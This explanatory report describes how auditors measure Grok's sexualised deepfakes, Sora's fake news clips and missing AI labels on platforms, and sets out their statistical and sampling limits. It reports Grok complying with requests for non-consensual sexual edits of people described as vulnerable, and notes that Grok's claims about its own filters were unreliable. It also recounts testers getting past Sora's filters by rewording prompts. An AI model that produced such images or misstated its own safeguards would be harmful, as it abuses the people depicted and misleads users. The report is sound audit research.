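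Any error in the total causes a proportional error in the final estimate. Conger and colleagues multiplied a share of 41% by Tweet Binder's total of 4.4 million images. If Tweet Binder had missed a tenth of Grok's images, the true total would be about 4.9 million, and the estimate for sexualised women would rise from 1.8 million to 2.0 million. Outsiders cannot check the total against X's records. The percentage is more reliable because it stays the same if the missing images resemble the rest.

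Private use is by far the largest gap in the counts. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relays a report that "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Public posts on X can't be used to check this, because the report measures traffic rather than images, and because people using a private app may ask for quite different things from people replying to strangers in public.

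Auditors who rely on shared links see only a small part of what people make on Grok's own site. Pictures made there are private by default, and the public ones carry no timestamps, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), which summarises a Wired investigation. Without timestamps, an auditor can show that a sexual deepfake is still online but may be unable to show whether Grok made it before or after xAI promised to stop.

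Differences in coverage can also look like changes over time. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 55.8% of the targets on 4chan were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, and concluded that the abuse had shifted towards ordinary people. At least part of the increase comes from studying a different site, because MrDeepFakes, which featured prominently in the earlier research, allowed only celebrity targets. The abuse may well have shifted too, since the tools have become much easier to use.

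### What the categories mean

A classifier can judge from the picture alone whether it shows "minimal attire" or is "sexualised". To judge whether someone has been "undressed", an auditor also needs the original photograph, because the word describes a change. Whether a picture is "non-consensual" depends on what the person in it agreed to, which may not be visible anywhere. The table applies the auditors' categories to five kinds of picture that Grok was asked to make.

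| Picture | Minimal attire (Bouchaud) | Sexualised woman (Conger and colleagues) | Sexualised (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | Non-consensual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clothed woman put into a bikini by a stranger | Yes | Probably | Yes | Almost certainly |
| An adult performer undressed at her own request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk in a bikini, in a picture he shared himself | Yes | No | Yes | No |
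| A woman in ordinary clothes in a sexual pose | No | Probably | Yes | Unknown |
| A teenager's selfie changed to show an SS uniform, at a stranger's request | No | No | No | Almost certainly |

The counts of sexualised images include some harmless pictures and omit some abusive ones. They also give every picture the same weight. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis. That image counts the same as a performer's edited photograph of herself.

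The Center worked without prompts or original photographs, so its count would include someone who posted a picture of herself in a swimsuit and asked Grok to change the sky. Auditors could get closer to measuring consent by collecting the whole thread and counting cases where the requester was not the person who posted the photograph. This measure would still be imperfect, because people also post photographs of others, and some performers invite their followers to edit their pictures.

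A picture can't establish someone's age. Bouchaud's classifier put the median apparent age of the women in Grok's images at 22.5 and classified 92% of them as under 30. With so many faces close to 18, an error of two or three years in the estimates would move many pictures across that line. Grok may also make a person look older or younger while changing their clothes.

Because of these differences, a single set of pictures could produce shares of 41%, 53% and 65%. Suppose that, of 100 Grok pictures, 43 show women in minimal attire, 10 show men in minimal attire, and 12 show people who are dressed but in sexual poses. Bouchaud's definition would give 53%, and the Center's would give 65%. Conger and colleagues counted only women and reported "at least" 41%, which is consistent with either figure. This example doesn't prove that the three audits agree, because their collections covered different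 days.

Oh's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which TechSpot repeated, is harder to reconcile with the other counts. In Bouchaud's collection, 94% of images showed a person. If that was also true on the day Oh studied, nine in ten pictures of people would have to be sexualised for the 85% figure to be right. A looser category such as "sexually suggestive" might explain some of the difference.

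### How the figures change in retelling

The original reports include most of these qualifications, but other people often omit them when repeating the numbers. Even the lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on press investigations, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

Bouchaud wrote that 53% of the images in a collection from the @Grok account contained people in minimal attire. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* opened by saying that more than half of all AI-generated images on X showed adults and children "with their clothes digitally removed". But Bouchaud's figure covers only images from @Grok, and X users also post pictures from many other generators. The figure also describes what people were wearing, which doesn't show that their clothes had been digitally removed.

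The figure for young people went through a similar change. Bouchaud's 2% covered everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. A few days later, The Independent's *X users generating sexual images of children as young as 13* (2026) quoted AI Forensics' co-founder Salvatore Romano saying that at least 2% of the images were "to some degree related to" people who appeared to be under 18. Readers who saw that headline would naturally take the 2% as the share of sexual images of children. The share Bouchaud confirmed by hand was 0.15%, about a thirteenth as large. AI Forensics clarified in a footnote to its later policy brief that the people in the 2% were "not necessarily in minimal attire".

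The same brief described Bouchaud's 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok as 50,000 image prompts, which could overstate the number of image requests by a factor of up to four. The AI Forensics web page announcing the report had called them "requests made by users", which is still defensible because people's requests to Grok also include questions.

A spokesperson for the Center also claimed more manual review than its report describes. The spokesperson told the local news site South West Londoner, for *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample". The report describes manual review only for the images of children, and the 3 million figure is based on an AI tool's classifications.

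The most common addition was a claim that the images were non-consensual. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry in its incident database titled *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*. The entry gives the figure as around 3 million non-consensual images, although the Center had said that it did not assess consent. The database labels the summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but someone who sees only the title in a search result will miss both notices. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) similarly went further than Oh's count, whose category was "sexually suggestive or nudifying".

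Other retellings called the images child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a legal classification that the auditors had not made. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* said the Center had found Grok creating "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds". In December 2026, Vergnolle wrote that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, linking to the Center's report. The Center's category includes ordinary swimwear, and the Center did not sort the images by any country's legal definition. "At least" also misdescribes the estimate, because 23,000 is near the middle of a range that starts at about 19,000. The true number of sexualised images of children could still be higher than 23,000, because the Center counted only people who were clearly under 18.

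## How do auditors test what they cannot watch?

The counts of the @Grok account leave out everything people make privately on Grok's website and in its app. Auditors can study this private output by searching for what users have shared or by giving the system their own requests.

### Shared links and public galleries

Outsiders can find shared conversations more easily at some companies than at others. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Grok's website published the links automatically, and the share button carried no warning that a chat could become public. Anthropic, by contrast, told Axios that it gives search engines no list of shared Claude chats, so they appear in search results only after someone has posted the link where a search engine can see it. Axios reported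 in *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) that its reporters could use Google to find apps and documents made with Claude, but not conversations.

An auditor who found more abusive material in shared links to Grok conversations than in links to Claude conversations might be measuring how the companies publish links rather than how the models behave. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of publicly shared conversations from five chatbots, has this problem. ChatGPT accounts for over 70% of the dataset and Claude for less than 1%, and the paper cannot establish how much of that imbalance comes from its own sampling.

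In early January 2026, AI Forensics worked with Wired on material from Grok's website. The material was far more explicit than the @Grok account's pictures and included full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics, working alone, then analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates that analysis to 19 January, five days after X announced that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing.

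AI Forensics found that the "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who might be minors. The group gave no percentage and did not explain how it had obtained or chosen the conversations. Shared links are the most likely source, since the same brief discusses them.

Wired returned to Grok's website in June 2026. IBTimes UK recounts that Wired's reporters went through hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of highly sexualised, non-consensual images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. Some of the material was animated or obviously artificial, while some looked like photographs. After Wired asked xAI and X about the material, it disappeared from Grok.com, and X took down the corresponding links.

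Discoveries like these can't show what share of a system's output is abusive because, as *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, researchers see a shared conversation only if a user chose to create or circulate a link and the link then became discoverable.

The effect of this selection can be enormous. Suppose that a share *p* of all private images is sexual, and that a sexual image is *r* times as likely as any other image to be shared and found. The sexual share of the auditor's collection will be

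*r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + 1 − *p*)

Let *r* be how many times more likely a sexual image is to enter the collection than a non-sexual one. If 10% of private images are sexual, they will make up 69% of the collection when *r* is 20, but only 5% when *r* is one half. Outsiders don't know *r*, or even whether it is above or below 1. *ShareChat* suggests that people mostly share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, which would make sexual images rarer in the collection than in private use, but people who trade pornographic clips have an incentive to share sexual material.

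Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people for their complete histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export all their conversations, 202,590 in total. Complete histories let researchers estimate prevalence among the participants, although these volunteers were not representative of the population. The method probably works much better for health questions than for image abuse, because few people who make sexual fakes of someone they know would share their histories, even for payment.

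### Designing a prompt test

In a prompt test, auditors see every result, including refusals. In a well-designed test, they use new accounts, run a fixed list of prompts repeatedly, run the same prompts on rival systems, choose a scoring rule in advance, and record the date and model version. Audits of demographic bias tend to follow this design most closely, partly because auditors can legally generate thousands of pictures of nurses and programmers.

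Newsrooms helped popularise such audits in 2023. Bloomberg made more than 5,000 images with the open model Stable Diffusion to compare how it depicted people in well-paid and low-paid jobs. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, made 3,000 images with Midjourney to see how it depicted different countries.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) used only four prompts, all close variants of "a person, photorealistic", and ran each one 400 times on each of two models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. A fixed list stops auditors from rewording a prompt until they get a striking result. Repetition matters because a generator can return very different pictures for the same prompt.

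More than 96% of the people in the pictures from both Gemini and GPT Image appeared white, but Gemini produced more women and GPT Image more men. Someone who had tested only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about image generators in general.

Balestrio tested the latest public versions as of 28 January 2026, through the cloud services that Google and Microsoft offer to developers. The results may not hold for the Gemini and ChatGPT apps, which can filter or reword requests. The date matters because a company can change its filters overnight without renaming the product.

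With too few runs, the margin of error is too wide for the result to mean much. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) includes a small trial of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with 20 pictures per occupation. Men made up 35% of the nurses, with a margin of error of 20.9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. The paper rightly treats this figure as only indicative.

New accounts matter mainly in tests of apps, because an app may adapt to a user's earlier conversations, stated age or subscription. A journalist who has spent weeks trying offensive prompts may therefore get different results from an ordinary user.

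If auditors decide what counts as a failure after seeing the pictures, they can, even unintentionally, choose the scoring rule that gives the most dramatic result. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* by registering their main analyses in advance. They gave 27 image generators prompts that never mentioned looks, and compared the attractiveness of the 51,300 resulting faces with that of photographed people. On average, faces from prompts for white people scored highest and faces from prompts for Nigerians lowest.

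The scoring software might have favoured white faces, so the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people. With one of the scoring models, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images. A constant bias in the software therefore can't explain the whole gap in the generated images.

Alvero and colleagues also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the faces. Between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, the faces' advantage over photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the software's scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in the human ratings. An auditor who relied on the software alone would have concluded that Midjourney's faces had become more like ordinary people, an improvement the human raters didn't see.

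For some categories, experts can score every output by hand. In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two anaesthetists classified 4,400 pictures of medical staff from four generators. Men made up 68.5% on average and up to 90% in leadership roles. To decide whether a generator exaggerates an imbalance, an auditor needs a benchmark, such as the share of those jobs held by men. Without one, the auditor can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from the profession and how much from the model.

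### The Reuters test

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February 2026, describes a prompt test of Grok run after X announced its new limits. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the fullest account of the method.

Reuters studied how Grok responded to requests for non-consensual images without using strangers' photographs. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They falsely told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to any editing, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

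In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. At least three cases included both warnings.

Reuters ran a second round on 27 and 28 January, five days after it first asked for comment. This time Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. Reuters couldn't determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. It was right to be cautious, because a difference at least this large would occur between two such rounds about one time in ten even if Grok hadn't changed and the prompts were equally demanding.

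The unsuccessful requests are also hard to interpret. Of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualised image of the person, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok did not respond, gave a generic error message or returned pictures of different, apparently AI-generated people. Some of these may have been safeguards and others technical faults. Across both rounds, Grok complied with 74 of 98 prompts, or 76%. Excluding the 17 unclear outcomes would raise the rate to 74 of 81, or 91%. Auditors should decide in advance which rate to report.

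Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. This was probably the most damaging result for xAI, because it undercuts any defence that the requests were too hard for a current system to recognise.

The test had two gaps. Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so its results don't show whether Grok would have produced them. (Auditors can't safely test for sexual images of children, because making one is a crime in many countries.) X had also announced that some restrictions would apply only where the restricted images are illegal. The published totals combine the American and British reporters' results, so they don't show whether Grok was stricter in one country than in the other.

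### Testing with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) focused much more on the accounts. The American non-profit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to 22 January 2026 with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Its testers used the iPhone app, the website and the @Grok account on X, with free and paid plans and with "Kids Mode" on and off. In the app, they gave true ages on some accounts and false ones on others. The website did not ask for an age.

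The testers obtained sexualised images even in Kids Mode. As of 15 January, they found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes with a free account, despite X's subscriber restriction and its new limits on editing real people.

Testing several versions of Grok was useful because none was safer in every respect. Common Sense Media found that the @Grok account on X was more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app. But AI Forensics found far more sexually explicit material from Grok's website and app than from the X account.

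The assessment's weakness is that its methodology lists devices, plans and dates but not the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether a sexualised picture in Kids Mode took one request or fifty. One such picture may be reason enough for a parent to refuse the app. But without that number, another group could not repeat the test six months later and say whether Grok had improved. The testing period also included X's changes of 9 and 14 January, so an undated example may come from a version of Grok that no longer existed when the assessment appeared.

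### What a prompt test can establish

An auditor needs only one failure to prove that a safeguard can fail, but proving that it works is much harder because a run of refusals may just be luck.

On 20 January, Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image. Grok declined and, according to Desmarais, added that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it. At the rate Reuters measured a few days earlier, nearly one request in five would have produced no sexualised image, so a single refusal was weak evidence that the problem had been fixed. Grok's description of its own limits was even weaker evidence, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own filters.

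The calculation for longer runs is simple. If a safeguard fails at a rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *n* tests produce no failures, the highest plausible failure rate, *p*, is usually defined as the rate that would give this result 5% of the time. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is very close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

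| Attempts, all refused | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model refuses all 60 abusive requests in a test, its failure rate could still be about 5%. On a service that receives 100,000 abusive requests a day, that would mean up to 5,000 abusive images a day. Users can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 14 times is more likely than not to get an abusive image.

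The same reasoning applies to the rivals in the Reuters test, but the published account doesn't give the number of prompts each one received. A perfect record would rule out failure rates above about 3% if Reuters gave each rival all 98 prompts, but only those above 14% if it gave each one 20.

A perfect score on one list of prompts is weak evidence of how a model will handle a different list. IBTimes UK reports that when Wired tested several chatbots in June, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts, but Gemini refused one request and produced a problematic picture of a celebrity in response to another. Gemini had earlier scored perfectly in Reuters' test, but the prompts were different and the model may have changed since, so the two results don't contradict each other. Similarly, repeating a single prompt sixty times gives a failure rate only for that prompt.

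Prompt tests also can't show how often users encounter a failure. The number of abusive images depends on both how many people ask for them and how often the system complies, but a prompt test measures only compliance. Reuters' 82% is a share of the prompts that nine reporters wrote, and it would have been the same whether one Grok user in three made such requests or one in 10,000.

On a service with a public feed, auditors can fill this gap with a public-output audit. For a private app, they can't.

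### Do testers provoke the failures?

According to Common Sense Media, X and xAI blamed the deepfakes on users' requests and "adversarial hacking" of Grok. This is a partly valid objection to prompt tests in general, because people with enough skill and patience can get almost any model to misbehave, and their success is weak evidence of how the model behaves for everyone else.

Unrealistic prompting is a poor objection to the tests of January 2026. Reuters' prompts were unusual, since few real abusers would volunteer that their target was vulnerable or had refused consent. But those details gave Grok more reason to refuse, so it would have been more likely to fail a test without them. Common Sense Media avoided sophisticated techniques that most teenagers would not have known.

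The public feed provides the best evidence against the objection that auditors' requests provoke the results they report. Auditors had no influence on the requests there, and AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough to produce such results. The objection applies even less to bias audits such as Balestrio's, because a request for "a person" doesn't push the generator towards any particular result.

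The objection became more relevant as xAI tightened its filters. Common Sense Media noted that by mid-January some users were turning to less obvious wording and to virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. In June, Wired found that users often avoided explicit terms. IBTimes UK adds that researchers thought the filters introduced since January had reduced the undressing of real people.

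A test that uses only plain requests may miss much of the abuse a model still allows, while one that uses only disguised requests would exaggerate how easily a casual user could produce it. Auditors can avoid both errors by testing the two kinds of request separately and publishing a failure rate for each.

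## What have outside audits found about AI video and missing AI labels?

Late in 2025, outside auditors found that OpenAI's video generator Sora made realistic clips for most of the false news stories they tried. They also found that large platforms did not label most of the AI posts in their tests. The two findings usually concern different companies, because the second is mostly about platforms rather than generators.

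AI videos are harder to count than Grok's pictures on X because no single account posts all of a generator's clips. One user may post a clip on TikTok, a second may copy it to Instagram with new music, and a third may post a compressed version on X. An auditor who finds the third copy can't see the original request or the creation date, and often can't tell which model made the clip. No one outside the companies knows the total number of clips either, so auditors can't convert a share found in a sample into an overall count.

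### How auditors find AI clips

Clips with a visible watermark are the easiest to find. Sora stamped its name on every video, so the origin of watermarked clips is fairly certain. But people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove the mark. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a report for the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tried a free online tool that removed it in about four minutes and left only some blurring. Searching for watermarked clips therefore probably turns up too many jokes and too few serious fakes.

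Auditors can also search by hashtag. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) did this on TikTok and Instagram for AI Forensics in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*. A tag such as "#AI" mostly finds creators who admit to using AI, which would make disclosure look more common than it is. Tags for a news event avoid this bias, but someone then has to identify the AI clips.

Identifying AI video by eye is increasingly unreliable. The Markup (2026) and its partner newsroom CalMatters made dance videos with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. About a third of the clips had visible faults, such as a dancer whose appearance changed between frames or who moved unnaturally. An auditor relying on such faults would have missed the other two thirds, and dancing is probably harder to fake than a newsreader at a desk.

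General-purpose chatbots usually failed to recognise AI-generated video when NewsGuard tested three of them on Sora clips. The Decoder reports that Grok missed 95% of the clips, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Their answers seldom mentioned that they couldn't do the task, and ChatGPT's did so in only 2.5% of tests.

Auditors can also start from accounts already known to post AI video. This produces thousands of clips quickly, but they come from high-volume producers, so the sample leaves out someone who makes a single fake video of a neighbour.

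Auditors can open new accounts and record what the platform recommends. Tubefilter (2026) cites a test by the video-editing company Kapwing in which low-effort AI videos made up more than half of the posts recommended to new TikTok accounts. The test covers only what new users see, and someone who has used TikTok for years may get a very different feed.

In October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checked, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers look for claims that might mislead people, so this figure is not an estimate of how much of the internet is AI-generated.

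### How Content Credentials work and how they get lost

In principle, data embedded in the file could solve much of this problem. Content Credentials, for example, are a signed record of a file's origin that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

When a generator finishes a clip, its software writes a record naming the tool and stating that the clip is AI-generated. It also computes a hash, a short code that will almost certainly come out differently if anyone alters the clip. The software puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record. If both checks pass, the record came from the holder of the key and the clip hasn't changed since.

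The signature makes a record very hard to forge, but anyone can delete the record. It is usually stored in the file's metadata, the information saved alongside the picture and sound. Platforms routinely convert uploaded videos into smaller files, which removes the record unless the platform deliberately preserves it. A screen recording loses it too, so a missing record is not evidence that footage is real.

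Fortune (2024) reported that Adobe's approach to lost metadata is to combine the signed metadata with an invisible watermark and a digital fingerprint. The watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound, and the fingerprint is a compact description of the content that software can match against a database. People can use either to find the original record after the metadata is gone, if the database exists and outsiders can search it. OpenAI told Rubinson and Chomnalez that it could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but its search tools were internal.

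### Audits of the generators

In the best-documented test of Sora, two NewsGuard analysts took 20 false claims that had spread online between 24 September and 10 October 2025. They typed each into Sora as a plain description of a scene, such as a German official signing a secret deal to accept migrants from Britain. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice, for example by asking for a news report or replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official".

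Sora produced videos for 11 of the 20 claims at the first attempt. It refused the other nine, but produced videos for five of them after the prompts were reworded, bringing the total to 16, or 80%. These included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, and some were more convincing than the material that first spread the claim.

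The 80% rate depends on how NewsGuard chose its claims. The analysts skipped six recent claims about named public officials because OpenAI said Sora would refuse to depict public figures. If they had included those six and Sora had refused them all, the rate would have been 16 of 26, or 62%. With only 20 claims, sampling error also puts the rate anywhere from roughly 58% to 92%. Even at the lower figures, Sora's filters would be a weak obstacle to this kind of request.

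The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested how generators handle famous people, which NewsGuard had left out. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Sora was highly restrictive, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the people, and Grok had no apparent limits. So OpenAI's video filters were strict about famous people but lax about invented events, and either test alone would have given a misleading picture of Sora.

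The NewsGuard analysts also got around Sora's rule on public figures. On 10 October, they asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief" and got videos of a man resembling Volodymyr Zelensky. The same request failed when tried from several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have changed the filter in between, or the first success may have been luck.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran 50 prompts on four video systems, including Sora and Google's Veo, to test for hateful content. At least 40% of the tests produced antisemitic or extremist videos, according to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*. That figure can't be compared with NewsGuard's 80% because the requests were so different.

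A generator can fail such a test without anyone having been deceived. NewsGuard's prompts did not say that the claims were false, and a comedian could reasonably have asked for some of the same scenes. The harm depends largely on what happens after the user downloads the clip. NewsGuard also reported that three Sora videos had gone viral as supposed proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. They drew millions of views with the watermark still in place, and many viewers seemed to believe them. In the test, Sora refused four claims, including one that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters, but other users had evidently found a way to get something very similar.

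### Audits of the platforms' labels

Auditors can test labelling by uploading their own AI-generated files and checking whether a label appears. Because they know where each file came from, they avoid the classifier errors that complicated the Grok counts.

The Washington Post posted an AI video with an embedded marker on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was AI-generated, and it did so inside the description, where few viewers would look. All eight removed the marker, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The generator had embedded the marker, so the platforms were responsible for these failures. A platform can disclose a clip's origin and still remove the marker, as YouTube did, which leaves outsiders unable to check the disclosure from the published copy. The test used only one clip, so it can't show how often each platform fails.

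Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, released its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

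For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105, or 14%.

The reasons for the missing labels were mostly technical. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that Google and OpenAI put their AI notice inside Content Credentials, while Meta used an older metadata field. LinkedIn apparently read only the credentials, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram seemed to read only the older field. Pinterest read both but couldn't handle the more complex version of the credentials that Google used.

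LinkedIn and Pinterest probably tied at 67% because each recognised files from two of the three companies. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's files, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%. If it had used only Meta's, LinkedIn would have scored zero. The percentages depend heavily on which generators the auditor chooses, and testing a thousand more files from the same three companies wouldn't change that. A grid showing each generator's results on each platform is much more informative than a ranking.

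Blame is also harder to assign than in the Washington Post's test. When LinkedIn missed a picture from Meta's generator, Meta could have prevented the miss by adding Content Credentials, or LinkedIn could have done so by reading the older field. Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits, but Google had also begun to apply credentials more consistently, which may explain some of the improvement.

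Neither audit's headline figures count cases where a platform labels real footage as AI, so a platform that put an AI label on everything would have scored 100%. A fuller test would also include uploads of real videos.

### AI accounts on TikTok

Indicator's files came fairly directly from the generators. AI Forensics studied 354 TikTok accounts in 20 languages over one month to see what happens to AI content in ordinary circulation. It uses the term "agentic AI accounts" for these accounts, which use AI tools to post in bulk and find out what TikTok's recommendation system promotes.

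AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) counted more than 43,000 posts, most of them AI-made, with 4.5 billion views in total. The accounts averaged about 120 posts each, and the posts about 105,000 views each. Nearly a third of the accounts, and half of the ten largest, posted content that sexualised female bodies, including those of minors. Other accounts posted false news or, according to AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, fake medical advice.

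TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of this content as AI-generated, or at most about 600 posts. Creators can also add labels, so the total share of labelled posts may have been higher. The annotators identified posts by hand and acknowledged that they may have made occasional mistakes, but TikTok's rate would still be very low even if they had misidentified thousands of posts.

Indicator's result for TikTok a few months later was far better, at about a third. TikTok may have improved, but the samples also differed. Indicator used fresh files from three large companies, which are close to the best case for automatic labelling. High-volume accounts often run their clips through other tools before posting, which can destroy the metadata, and some may use generators that never add any. AI Forensics' figure probably better reflects what TikTok users saw from such accounts, though it doesn't represent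 AI video on TikTok as a whole.

TikTok has since said that it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to the influencer-marketing company Make Influence (2026). Nobody outside TikTok knows how many AI videos it hosts, so the share it labels could still be very low.

Unlabelled clips can reach a large audience quickly. A TikTok video in which Donald Trump seemed to berate his Cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein had no AI label, and more than 3 million people viewed it within days (The Star, 2025). Better labels might have limited effects, however, since Tubefilter cites a 2025 study in which labels did not significantly change how users engaged with posts.

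### What has changed since the audits

The table gives the company or companies that each result concerns and what has happened since.

| Audit | Companies concerned | Position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, false claims | OpenAI | Sora's app and website closed in April 2026 |
| Tow Center, public figures | Makers of six generators, including OpenAI and xAI | Sora closed; xAI announced limits on Grok's edits of real people in January |
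| Anti-Defamation League, hateful content | Makers of four video systems, including Google and OpenAI | Sora closed; Google still develops video generators |
| Washington Post, one clip | Eight platforms | YouTube and TikTok both improved in Indicator's second audit |
| Indicator, labels | Google, Meta and OpenAI for marking files; five platforms for labelling them | OpenAI and Meta have added invisible watermarks |
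| AI Forensics, bulk accounts | TikTok | TikTok revised its approach to labels in July and released a detector |

Nobody can now repeat NewsGuard's test on the same product, because OpenAI has shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, when Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said outside developers would lose access on 24 September. OpenAI said it would eventually delete users' Sora data, which could make old clips harder to trace. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the product might return.

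Video generators remain widely available after Sora's closure. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, added its Seedance 2.0 model to CapCut, an editing app with hundreds of millions of users, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Paying users in much of the world can use the model there. Results for Sora do not show how Seedance handles false claims.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found in October that OpenAI's image generator made images supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections 80% of the time. The match with Sora's earlier 80% is a coincidence, since the product and claims were different. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers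 with false stories about European leaders.

Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the EU have required companies that make AI generators to offer a public tool for recognising their own output. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked thirteen companies and found that seven appeared to have no such tool. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

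With good detectors, auditors could collect TikTok posts at random, run each through every company's detector and estimate each generator's share. For now, the detectors would miss too many clips. EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters, notes that OpenAI's detector accepts images and audio but not video, and that heavy compression can make Google's fail. Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after Reuters cropped them. Nvidia's detector looks for statistical traces of AI instead of a watermark, so in principle it could work on clips from many generators, but the broadcasters had mixed results with the demonstration version.

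## What legal risks do auditors run when the output is illegal?

Auditors get the best estimates when they collect pictures without filtering them by content, but an unfiltered sample may contain CSAM. In many countries it is a crime to save such a picture, open it deliberately or send it to a colleague for a second opinion, often even if the auditor has good intentions.

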